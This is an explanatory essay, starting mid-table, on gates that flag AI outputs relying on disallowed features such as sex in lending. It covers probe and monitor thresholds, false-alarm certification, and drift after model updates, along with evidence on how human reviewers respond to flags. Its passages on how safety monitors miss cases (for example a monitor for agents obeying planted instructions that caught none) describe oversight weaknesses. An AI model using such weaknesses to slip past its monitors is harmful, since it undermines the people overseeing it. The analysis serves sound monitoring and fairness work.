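|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| The model will refuse | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | Activations at the last token | 0.803 | 5% | 53% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | Average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
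| A browser agent will fail its task | Activations at the last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The fourth row is the most extreme example. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 bad cases at the 5% limit, partly because the two figures are calculated differently. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and calculated this AUROC over individual attempts, but set the threshold using the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case. A few safe attempts with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of all the unsafe attempts while hardly changing the AUROC.

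Gao classes this test as having too little data because it had only 38 bad cases and the plan called for at least 40. Still, none of the 38 was caught, which would be unlikely if the true detection rate were above about 9%.

Training a monitor for the false-positive rate at which it will be used can help. When Gao optimized the refusal monitor for false-positive rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method isn't reliable, because a version optimized for the 5% limit had worse detection at that limit. None of the four tasks involves disallowed features, and the models are small, so the table can't be used to predict how a reliance probe would perform, but it does show that a deployer can't choose a probe by AUROC.

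### Ten checks on one output

A gate often checks the same case more than once. It may test for ten disallowed features, or inspect each of ten steps that an agent takes. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40.1\%.$$

The lender would then get nearly 4,000 false flags a day instead of 495. Gao points out that the false-alarm rate for a single check does not determine the rate for the whole case. The rate for the case stays at 5% if all ten checks raise false alarms on the same cases, and reaches 50% if no two ever do.

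One remedy is to raise the threshold for each check. Ten independent checks with false-positive rates of about 0.5% each give about 5% overall. But if the checks overlap, the thresholds will be higher than necessary, and the system will miss tainted outputs for no benefit. The alternative is to set a single threshold on the highest of the ten scores. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do the equivalent for text that a model writes step by step, counting a safe output as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold.

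### How many sound cases a threshold needs

A gate that flags none of 20 sound test cases may still have a false-positive rate of 10%. To certify a limit, a deployer needs enough cases to make such luck unlikely. Suppose it scores $m$ independent sound cases and sets the threshold so that the gate flags only outputs scoring above all of them. The true false-positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if all $m$ cases happened to fall outside the top $\alpha$ of scores, which has a probability of at most $(1 - \alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident, the deployer needs

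$$(1 - \alpha)^m \leq 0.05, \quad \text{that is,} \quad m \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log (1 - \alpha)}.$$

This gives the 59 cases that Gao reports for a 5% limit. A 10% limit needs 29 cases, and a 1% limit needs 299. With more cases, the deployer can set a lower threshold. For example, with 100 cases the deployer can use the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for the browser agent, too few for either limit, so the table gives no threshold for it.

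Schirmer and colleagues also describe a rule that needs fewer cases but gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the false-positive rate below the limit on average, over all the sets of test cases that the deployer might have drawn. If the gate flags $k$ of $n$ sound cases, the rule requires $(k + 1)/(n + 1)$ to be no more than the limit. With a 5% limit, this allows 9 false alarms in 199 cases, or none in 19. But a deployer that relies on 19 cases has about a 38% chance of getting a true rate above 5%, so the stronger guarantee is the relevant one for a single bank installing a single gate.

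Both guarantees limit only false alarms. A threshold above the highest of 59 scores may also be above the score of every tainted output, in which case the gate would block none of them. Both guarantees also assume that the test cases are independent, so ten versions of one applicant's résumé count as one case, and that they resemble the cases the gate will check. In Gao's test with planted instructions, a threshold based on 100 safe cases had a certified false-alarm limit of 8.9%, but the monitor flagged 14 of the 75 new safe cases, or 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same population, the probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%.

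Changes in traffic can also reduce false alarms. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless conversations from a deliberately difficult mix. At that threshold, it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless questions about security. A lender should therefore certify its threshold on its own applications, and again for each new product.

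With the rerun test, collecting 299 sound cases is practical for a field such as sex, but it is much harder for a proxy.

### What activations can add

Gao also proves that activations contain no information beyond the full input. Let $O$ be everything the model has read and written up to the moment of the check, and let $A$ be its activations. The model computes $A$ from $O$, so anyone who has $O$ and the model can compute $A$ too. For any outcome $Y$ that a monitor tries to predict,

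$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0,$$

where the left-hand side is the amount of information that $A$ adds about $Y$ for someone who already has $O$. Any rule that reads activations is therefore equivalent to some rule that reads the text, because the text rule could begin by running the model.

The proof compares ideal monitors with unlimited data and computing power. Real text monitors fall short of that, so activations can help a great deal. On high-stakes requests, adding activations to Gao's text monitor raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. On planted instructions, a more sophisticated text monitor caught the same 22 of 38 bad cases at the 10% limit with and without activations.

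The same holds for reliance in a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, so the reason to use a probe is that it needs less compute or fewer training examples than the alternatives. The exception is when a text monitor has access to less text than the model, for example because a vendor hides the model's instructions or its thinking text. The model's activations can then carry information that the monitor lacks.

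### When the model changes

A threshold can also become wrong when the model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version but kept the same probes and thresholds, as a deployer might when a vendor releases an update.

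In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. At the lender, the same increase would raise false flags from 99 a day to about 1,500. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79% instead of 40%, because the update had in effect lowered the threshold.

AUROC barely moved because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of sound outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their average, so the gate flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, tainted or sound, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC. But the threshold is now 1.03 above the average, and the gate flags 15% of sound outputs. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim found that the changes in average and spread together predicted the new false-positive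 rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests, although the fit was worse where the rate had changed most.

The researchers ran two sets of nine tests. In the first set, which mostly covered updates from a raw model to one that follows instructions, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the second set, which covered updates between models that mostly followed instructions already, the rate at least doubled in two tests and fell to about a twentieth of its previous level in one, where detection also dropped from 74% to 37%. The two sets also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in all 18 tests.

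To correct the threshold after a model update, the deployer runs a saved set of benign prompts through the new model and adjusts the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. This requires no new labels. In the first nine tests, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%. It doesn't restore detection. In the worst case, the detection rate was 35% after the adjustment, compared with 40% before the update.

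To find out whether a reset is needed, the deployer can estimate the new false-positive rate from the average and spread of the scores on the stored prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests across many layers of the models, this check caught 92% of the harmful changes and cleared 90% of the others, while a check based on AUROC caught 2% of the harmful changes.

For a gate on reliance, the repair needs an extra step because a sound output, unlike a benign prompt, may not stay sound when the model changes. The new model may rely on sex where the old one did not. The lender has to repeat the rerun test on its stored applications with the new model, discard those whose outputs now rely on sex, and set the threshold on the rest.

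### Who bears the false alarms

An overall false-positive rate of 5% can be an average of 3.9% for nine-tenths of applicants and 15% for the rest. This can happen when the gate's score is less accurate for some groups. Suppose two groups have the same average score on sound outputs, but the smaller group's scores are spread 30% more widely. A threshold that flags 5% of the larger group's sound outputs then flags 10% of the smaller group's.

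Explanations differ in quality between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that simple explanations matched the models they described up to 21% less closely for disadvantaged groups than on average. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) found such gaps more often with SHAP and Integrated Gradients than with other methods.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms for everyone but can increase the ratio between groups' false-alarm rates. In the example, a threshold that flags 1% of the larger group flags 3.7% of the smaller one, so the ratio rises from about 2 to 3.7. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reports a larger increase in census data, using an alert triggered when a person matches enough characteristics. With a threshold of three matches, the false-alert rates for the most and least exposed groups were 70% and 17%.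 With seven, they were 7.7% and about 0.07%. The gap shrank from 53 percentage points to less than 8, but the ratio rose from 4 to 107.

A filter may detect harmful prompts equally well across groups but raise more false alarms for one of them. *Not Safe for All* (2026) studied a safety filter for image generators that had been trained on few prompts in dialect. It caught harmful prompts equally well in dialect and in standard English, but its false-positive rate was 5.24 percentage points higher for dialect. Sampling the two kinds of prompt equally often during training cut the gap to 3.00 points.

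The cause may also be what people write about. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a hate-speech classifier wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the differences between groups shrank toward zero when the wording was the same. People in that group would still have had more of their statements blocked, even though the classifier was not reacting to the group's name.

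A deployer can limit the false-positive rate for the worst-affected group instead of the average rate. This requires enough sound cases from each group (59 for a 5% limit), which is difficult when groups are small. In Gao's test of planted instructions, the text monitor's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall and 14.3% for tasks in one messaging app, but the difference came from only two false alarms.

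Separate thresholds for men and women would equalize false-alarm rates, but the gate would then treat two otherwise identical applications differently because of sex. A single threshold that keeps false alarms low enough for the worst-affected group avoids this, but it catches fewer outputs that rely on disallowed features. Limiting false alarms also doesn't remove the gaps between groups that arise when a model abstains because it is uncertain.

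### Delay and computing cost

The cost $c$ in the formula covers only reviews. It excludes the computation needed to score every output, including the thousands the gate never flags.

The time needed to compute attributions depends on the model. For a small tree-based classifier in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), an explanation took 0.16 milliseconds with a gradient method, 1.10 with SHAP and 24.4 with LIME, which fits a simple model around each case. For large pre-trained models of tabular data, *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average of 610 seconds for a general-purpose version of SHAP and 0.06 seconds for a model trained to produce its own explanations. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), several separately trained explainers took about 27 milliseconds per case,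 including the prediction, after a one-off set-up of 41 to 71 seconds.

A rerun test on one field doubles the computing but adds little delay, because the lender can run both versions at the same time. The computing required grows quickly when a model's answers are random and each version needs hundreds of runs. Hasić and colleagues' generated edits and Lyons Keenan and colleagues' anomaly detector are also slow, taking 12 to 71 seconds per case.

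A second language model that reads the reasoning takes a few seconds. *MCAIR* (2026) measured one to three seconds per case, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) about four. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a monitor as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of the service. Letting the monitor reason before it gives a score raises the cost further, often without improving its results. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), one monitor wrote 38 to 113 times as much text when it reasoned first, and its AUROC fell slightly. Another wrote 49 to 80 times as much, and its AUROC rose by 0.013 to 0.036.

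Probes are the fastest. In *MCAIR*, scoring took less than 0.2 milliseconds once the activations were available. A live service also has to hold back each piece of text until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect on a large model serving 64 users at once. When the probe shared the model's four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the drop in output to 0.6%.

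A gate can avoid most of this cost by running an expensive check only where a cheaper one is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues' combination of a probe and a language model cost about a fiftieth as much to run as the language model alone. The lender could likewise rerun only the decisions that a probe flags. If the probe flags 565 decisions at the loose threshold, and the reruns confirm 90% of the 70 tainted ones and clear 95% of the 495 sound ones, the lender is left with 63 correct flags and about 25 false ones. That is a precision of 72%, and it takes 565 reruns instead of 10,000.

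This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. The lender also still releases the 37 tainted decisions that at least one test missed. For a credit model that always gives the same answer to the same application, rerunning every case is still better.

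## What people do with a flag

The fourth premise of the argument for gating is that a withheld output is replaced by a better one. If a gate sends withheld outputs to a person, this depends on how often that person corrects tainted outputs and how often they make sound ones worse. The gate's net value also depends on these two rates. In experiments, people often follow a biased model even when an explanation exposes the bias. When an explanation does make them suspicious, they tend to reject good outputs along with bad ones.

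### Four possible responses

An *appropriate response* to a flag is to correct the output if it is tainted and to keep it if it is sound.

| | Reviewer changes the output | Reviewer keeps the output |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and tainted | Appropriate | The bad basis goes uncorrected |
| Flagged but sound | A sound output is lost | Appropriate |

Correcting a tainted output can mean keeping its conclusion but finding a valid reason for it. In the chest-drain example, if the lung is still collapsed, the radiologist corrects the report by examining the lung and reaching the same diagnosis from what it shows. Experiments rarely measure whether people do this. They usually count correct final answers, so a doctor who copies a tainted but true report scores as well as one who examines the lung.

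The share of appropriate responses is a misleading measure when most flags are false alarms. At the lender's loose threshold, 70 of the 565 daily flags are correct. A loan officer who dismisses every flag responds appropriately to 495 of them, or 88%, but fixes none of the 70 decisions that should change. An officer who overturns every flagged decision fixes all 70 but also changes 495 decisions that should have stood. The two rows of the table therefore need separate rates.

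### Hiding, warning and explaining

Suppose a model refuses a woman's loan application and the gate finds that the refusal relied on her sex. The lender can hide the refusal and give the loan officer only the application. It can show the refusal with a warning that it may depend on the applicant's sex. Or it can add an explanation, such as a chart of what each feature contributed.

A hidden output can't sway the officer unless the flag reveals it. For example, an officer who knows that the gate mostly flags refusals of women can guess what the model decided. Hiding the output also discards anything useful in it, and takes the most time because the officer has to decide the case from scratch. If the officer sees the output with a warning or an explanation, they can confirm the model's decision with one click, which is quicker but makes it easy to dismiss flags without reading them.

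In most experiments on biased models, participants see an output and an explanation but no flag, so they have to notice the problem themselves. Responding to a flag should be easier, so these experiments may underestimate how well people would work with a gate.

### Clinicians and a model that used age

The closest medical experiment is a randomized study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A model gave its own ratings for some patients. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had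 used.

The researchers had trained some of the models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

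The biased models lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heat maps recovered only about 2 of them. That recovery could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour attributes the result to clinicians having to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. A doctor can't tell from a bright patch over the ribs that the model is using the patient's age. A flag could give this information in words, but the study did not test one.

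The results also give a rough idea of when hiding an output is worthwhile. If a gate had hidden a biased prediction shown without a heat map, the clinicians would presumably have returned to their unaided accuracy, a gain of 11.3 points. Hiding a standard prediction would have cost them 2.9 points. If a share $P$ of the hidden predictions are biased, hiding helps on average when

$$11.3P > 2.9(1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > 20\%.$$

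With heat maps, hiding a biased prediction gains 9.1 points of accuracy and hiding a standard one loses 4.4, so at least 33% of the hidden predictions must be biased for clinicians to break even. A gate whose flags were right only 12% of the time would have made these clinicians less accurate. This estimate treats every biased prediction as tainted and every standard one as sound, and it ignores the clinicians' time. A less harmful bias would raise both break-even percentages.

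### Loan decisions with a visible gender or college

Explanations that name the feature don't solve the problem either. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether borrowers on a lending website would repay on time. Each person judged 20 applications with a model's help. The researchers assigned a gender to each real application so that women were more often late, and the model learned this pattern. In each set of ten applications, it predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time.

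Some participants saw each borrower's gender, while others saw the borrower's college instead, with attendance at a women's college serving as a proxy for gender. In both groups, some participants also saw a bar chart of how far each feature had pushed the model's prediction toward "on time" or "late".

After ten applications, the researchers warned everyone that the model favored men and failed the 80% rule, a common US test for discrimination. Among participants who saw applicants' colleges, some were also told which colleges were associated with women. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of women who participants thought would repay. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

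| What the researchers added | Gender visible | College visible |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, before any warning | −13* | −7* |
| Warning, without a bar chart | +6 | +3 |
| Warning and list of women's colleges, without a bar chart | – | +8 |
| Warning, with a bar chart | +8* | +7* |
| Warning and list of women's colleges, with a bar chart | – | +10* |

When gender was visible, the bar chart exposed the bias. Participants who saw the chart rated the model's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale, but also accepted more of its predictions against women. The chart had a similar effect on decisions when only the college was visible, but participants didn't notice the bias. One participant justified a prediction about a borrower from a women's college by writing that she "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalize a biased prediction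 instead of challenging it.

The warnings roughly undid this damage, but the decisions of participants who had both the chart and a warning showed no statistically significant improvement in fairness or accuracy over those of participants who had neither. Some participants trusted the model even after the warning, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

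Goyal and colleagues conclude that warnings work better alongside explanations, but the table supports this only weakly. The effects were similar in size without a chart, but those groups were smaller (45 to 51 people each, compared with 68 or 69 with a chart), so the same effect was less likely to reach significance.

The warning also differed from a gate's flag in that it described the model as a whole, so participants still had to work out which predictions to reverse. One participant suspected that an applicant had attended a women's college but couldn't tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory. With a flag on that application, the participant would have known, so a good gate might do better than these warnings did.

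Accuracy is a poor measure of success in this experiment. The researchers built the data so that women repaid late more often, so following the bias could make a participant more accurate. Accuracy rose when participants saw the bar chart, and it fell by about one point when the warnings led those who saw colleges to treat women more equally. A lender that judged its reviewers by past repayment records could have the same problem.

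### Overriding the wrong outputs

People may reject a model's output when they see that it used a sensitive feature, but they don't necessarily reject the right outputs. In a 2024 study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, people guessed someone's occupation from a short biography, with help from a model that made a recommendation and highlighted the words it had used. People overrode the model more often when it highlighted words that clearly indicated gender, and followed it more often when the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job. Neither kind of highlighting helped them distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Goyal and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of this work, add that people overrode the model even where doing so made the decisions less fair.

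This is a serious problem for a gate with many false alarms. Suppose that highlighting an applicant's sex makes loan officers overturn an extra 30% of flagged decisions, whether or not the flag is right. Among the 565 flagged decisions, the extra overrides would repair 21 tainted ones and change 149 sound ones. If the lender first reran the flagged decisions, which left 63 correct flags and about 25 false ones in the earlier example, the extra overrides would repair about 19 tainted decisions and change only 7 or 8 sound ones.

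Highlighting openly gendered words prompted overrides that tended to counteract gender stereotypes, but highlighting words that seemed relevant to the job led people to accept stereotyped errors. Proxies usually seem relevant, so a chart that attributes a refusal to the applicant's postcode may reassure a loan officer when the postcode is standing in for race.

Biased explanations may also have lasting effects. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions. The effect persisted when participants could no longer see the model's predictions or explanations. If this happens at work, a loan officer who sees many biased refusals could carry the bias into applications the gate sends over with the model's decision hidden.

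### Recruiters with and without a model

Wilson and colleagues tested biased recommendations on 528 people who screened résumés with simulated language models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that people followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when a model was only moderately biased by race. Without a model, or with an unbiased one, the participants chose candidates of every race at equal rates. This suggests that the bias came from the recommendations and that a gate hiding them would have prevented it. Wilson and colleagues also found that people were sometimes influenced even by recommendations they thought poorly of, so a warning may not be enough.

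Hiding the output doesn't help if the reviewer has the same bias as the model. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a model. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory model as one designed to be fair, so human oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair model, their decisions were less biased by gender but still reflected their own preferences. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a model.

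The two experiments reached different results on whether people are fair when they decide alone. They also used different participants, tasks and kinds of bias, so neither result shows whether a particular employer's recruiters are fair. An employer can find out by comparing how its recruiters treat otherwise identical résumés from men and women, before relying on those recruiters to correct a biased model.

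### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations have improved some medical decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. Some worked alone, and the others saw the output of GPT-4, a model several generations old, in one of three formats. The table shows how each format affected accuracy and how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong.

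| Format | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | +2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning gained the most in accuracy, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage persisted when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's output was of the same quality in every format.

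The figures on wrong diagnoses come from only four of the 20 cases, the ones GPT-4 got wrong when it reasoned step by step. Still, radiologists seem to have paid more attention to the diagnosis than to its justification, since whether the explanation was correct had little effect on how often they followed the diagnosis. A gate that shows reviewers a model's reasons depends on reviewers judging those reasons even when the diagnosis looks plausible.

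The ranked list had the worst effect here, even though it might seem a good way to keep a reviewer's mind open. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, most of the radiologists who saw the list adopted that choice anyway.

In dermatology, explanations had a smaller benefit. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the model's diagnosis, and later with an explanation that named features dermatologists use and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Because everyone saw the explanations second, familiarity with the images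 may account for some of the improvement.

Good explanations can also make people more vulnerable to bad ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested eight clinicians who chose insulin doses for hospital patients. Their average error was 1.14 units without the model, 1.01 with the model's recommended dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

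For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly made the explanations faulty by shuffling which factor had which effect, but left the model's recommended doses unchanged. The benefit, a combined measure of accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a harm, especially for the four less experienced clinicians. With so few people and cases, the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a concern for gates because attributions are often wrong in less obvious ways, and junior reviewers are the most likely to be assigned to check flags.

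### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used automatic warnings for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug that could harm the patient, the software interrupts with an alert, and the doctor can cancel the prescription or override the alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026), a review of 75 studies, reports that doctors consistently override more than 90% of drug interaction alerts.

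The override rate was even higher for allergy alerts at one large Alabama hospital. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 alerts from 2023, about 278 a day. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them and accepted about three a day.

Many of these overrides were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record. The rest concerned related drugs, many of which carry little risk. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues think the hospital might be able to safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts. They are cautious because a record that a patient received a drug doesn't prove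 that the patient tolerated it.

A high override rate therefore does not prove that doctors are ignoring good advice. It is more worrying that the rate hardly varied. Prescribers accepted 1.0% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 1.2% when the patient had no record of receiving it. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. These rates should have differed far more if prescribers had been weighing each alert. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they learn to anticipate false alerts and choose a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

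This habit is called *alert fatigue*, and the number of alerts appears to contribute to it. Alruwaili and colleagues cite a British study in which override rates rose with the volume of alerts, and another that linked high volumes to people relying on rules of thumb instead of analysis. According to research that Masud and colleagues cite, inappropriate overrides increase the risk of harm from a drug sixfold.

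The effect of volume probably carries over to flags about a model's reasons. A loan officer who finds that seven flags in eight are wrong has the same incentive to stop reading them as a doctor who gets 11 alerts for the same patient. The loan officer is also likely to get even worse feedback. A doctor who wrongly overrides an allergy alert may see the patient develop a rash, but a loan officer who wrongly dismisses a flag will probably never learn of the mistake.

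Flags are also harder to check than allergy alerts, which a doctor can check by asking whether the patient has taken the drug before. A flag is a claim about the model, so nothing in the loan application confirms or refutes it. A loan officer can check the flag only if the gate also provides evidence, such as the result of the rerun test.

Other differences favor flags. A drug alert asks doctors to reconsider a decision they have just made, while a reviewer who sees a flag is reconsidering a machine's decision, which may be easier to abandon. If the gate hides the output, the reviewer has nothing to override and has to make the decision, though fatigue could still make it a hasty one.

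### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and many medical devices that use AI. Kitahara and Yamaguchi point out that providers of recruitment systems must also document how they manage risks.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

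The act doesn't require systems to block flagged outputs, and it sets no minimum for how many bad outputs overseers must catch. Even if a lender trained its loan officers to recognize automation bias and let them reverse any decision, they might still uphold nearly every refusal that relied on a disallowed feature. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests this is a realistic danger. Counting reversals would not reveal the problem, because officers might be reversing sound decisions.

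The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and no later than August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The consolidated text of the act lists the dates now in force.

### Designs that have improved responses

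The best-supported design for withheld outputs is to tell reviewers that the system has deferred the case but not what it predicted. Bondi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with people classifying wildlife camera photographs, varying whether participants were told the model's prediction and whether they were told it had deferred. Participants were most accurate when told only about the deferral. Jabbour's clinicians and Wilson's résumé screeners did better without a model than with a biased one, which is consistent with this result. But Bondi and colleagues' model deferred because it was likely to be wrong, not because it had used a disallowed feature.

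A second option is to show reviewers similar past cases and how they turned out. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud as they predicted incomes and classified biographies. Seeing a score for each feature made participants more likely to follow the model's wrong predictions. Seeing two similar examples, each with the model's prediction and the correct answer, made them less likely to follow wrong predictions and helped them outperform both the model and people working alone. If the model had been wrong about a similar person, participants could see that it might be wrong again.

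This suits a system like IFAC, which already sends reviewers a comparison with similar people, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues studied a small group, most of whom had experience with machine learning, and they cite an earlier experiment in which examples worked less well than feature scores. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. In several, explanations based on examples or on medical concepts improved decisions, while attributions mainly improved clinicians' opinions of the model. But only eight of the studies had a low risk of bias.

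A third option is to make people think before they see or accept the model's answer. Chen and colleagues cite research in which slowing people down made them better at deciding when to follow a model, although they disliked the extra effort. A lender could ask its officers to record their own decisions before seeing the model's. The officers would still get any useful information in the output, but it would have less influence on their first judgment.

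The content of the explanation may also matter. *Fairness explanations* address whether a decision is fair. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that they made people's decisions fairer in an evaluation with parole decisions. This contrasts with the effect of Goyal and colleagues' bar charts, which showed only each feature's contribution.

Finally, a deployer can send fewer and better flags. Alruwaili and colleagues cite a study of US hospitals in which alerts tailored to the patient's kidney function led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts. Rerunning a lender's flagged decisions could have a similar effect, because it would clear most of the false alarms before an officer saw them.

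None of these experiments gave reviewers a flag indicating that a particular output relied on a disallowed feature, so a deployer has to test its own reviewers. For a field such as sex, the rerun test can identify past decisions that were tainted and others that were sound. The lender can mix 100 of each into the normal queue without telling the officers which they are. It should spread them thinly over several weeks, because a sudden run of correct flags would lead the officers to take flags more seriously than they normally do. If the officers repair 60 of the tainted decisions and spoil 5 of the sound ones, the true repair rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and the true spoil rate between 2% and 11%.

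## Rejecting the output or removing the feature

In the invented case of the re-expanded lung, the gate painted the chest drain out of the film, ran the classifier again and got a confidence of 0.34. It used this number only to decide to refer the film to a radiologist. The hospital could have reported 0.34 as the result, or painted out the drain on every film and skipped the gate. More generally, a deployer who can detect a disallowed feature may be able to stop the model from using it. If so, every case gets an answer, the outcome doesn't depend on how well reviewers respond to flags, and the people the model treats unfairly don't wait longer than everyone else.

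### Withholding the feature from the input

Removing a feature works best when it has its own input field. The loan model described earlier adds 0.60 to the score of every man. If the lender enters "man" on every application, the applicant's own answer can no longer affect the score. The average score rises by 0.30, because half the applicants are women, so the lender may have to raise its cutoff. But the lender no longer needs a gate to check the field.

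With free text, the easiest approach is to leave the feature in and tell the model to ignore it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this on 60 American résumés that a language model had rewritten in the standard Japanese format. They gave each résumé 12 men's and 12 women's first names, and five models scored every version from 1 to 10 for two jobs. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average. Telling the models to completely disregard the candidate's name and gender reduced this difference by only 0.02 points, which is within the margin of error.

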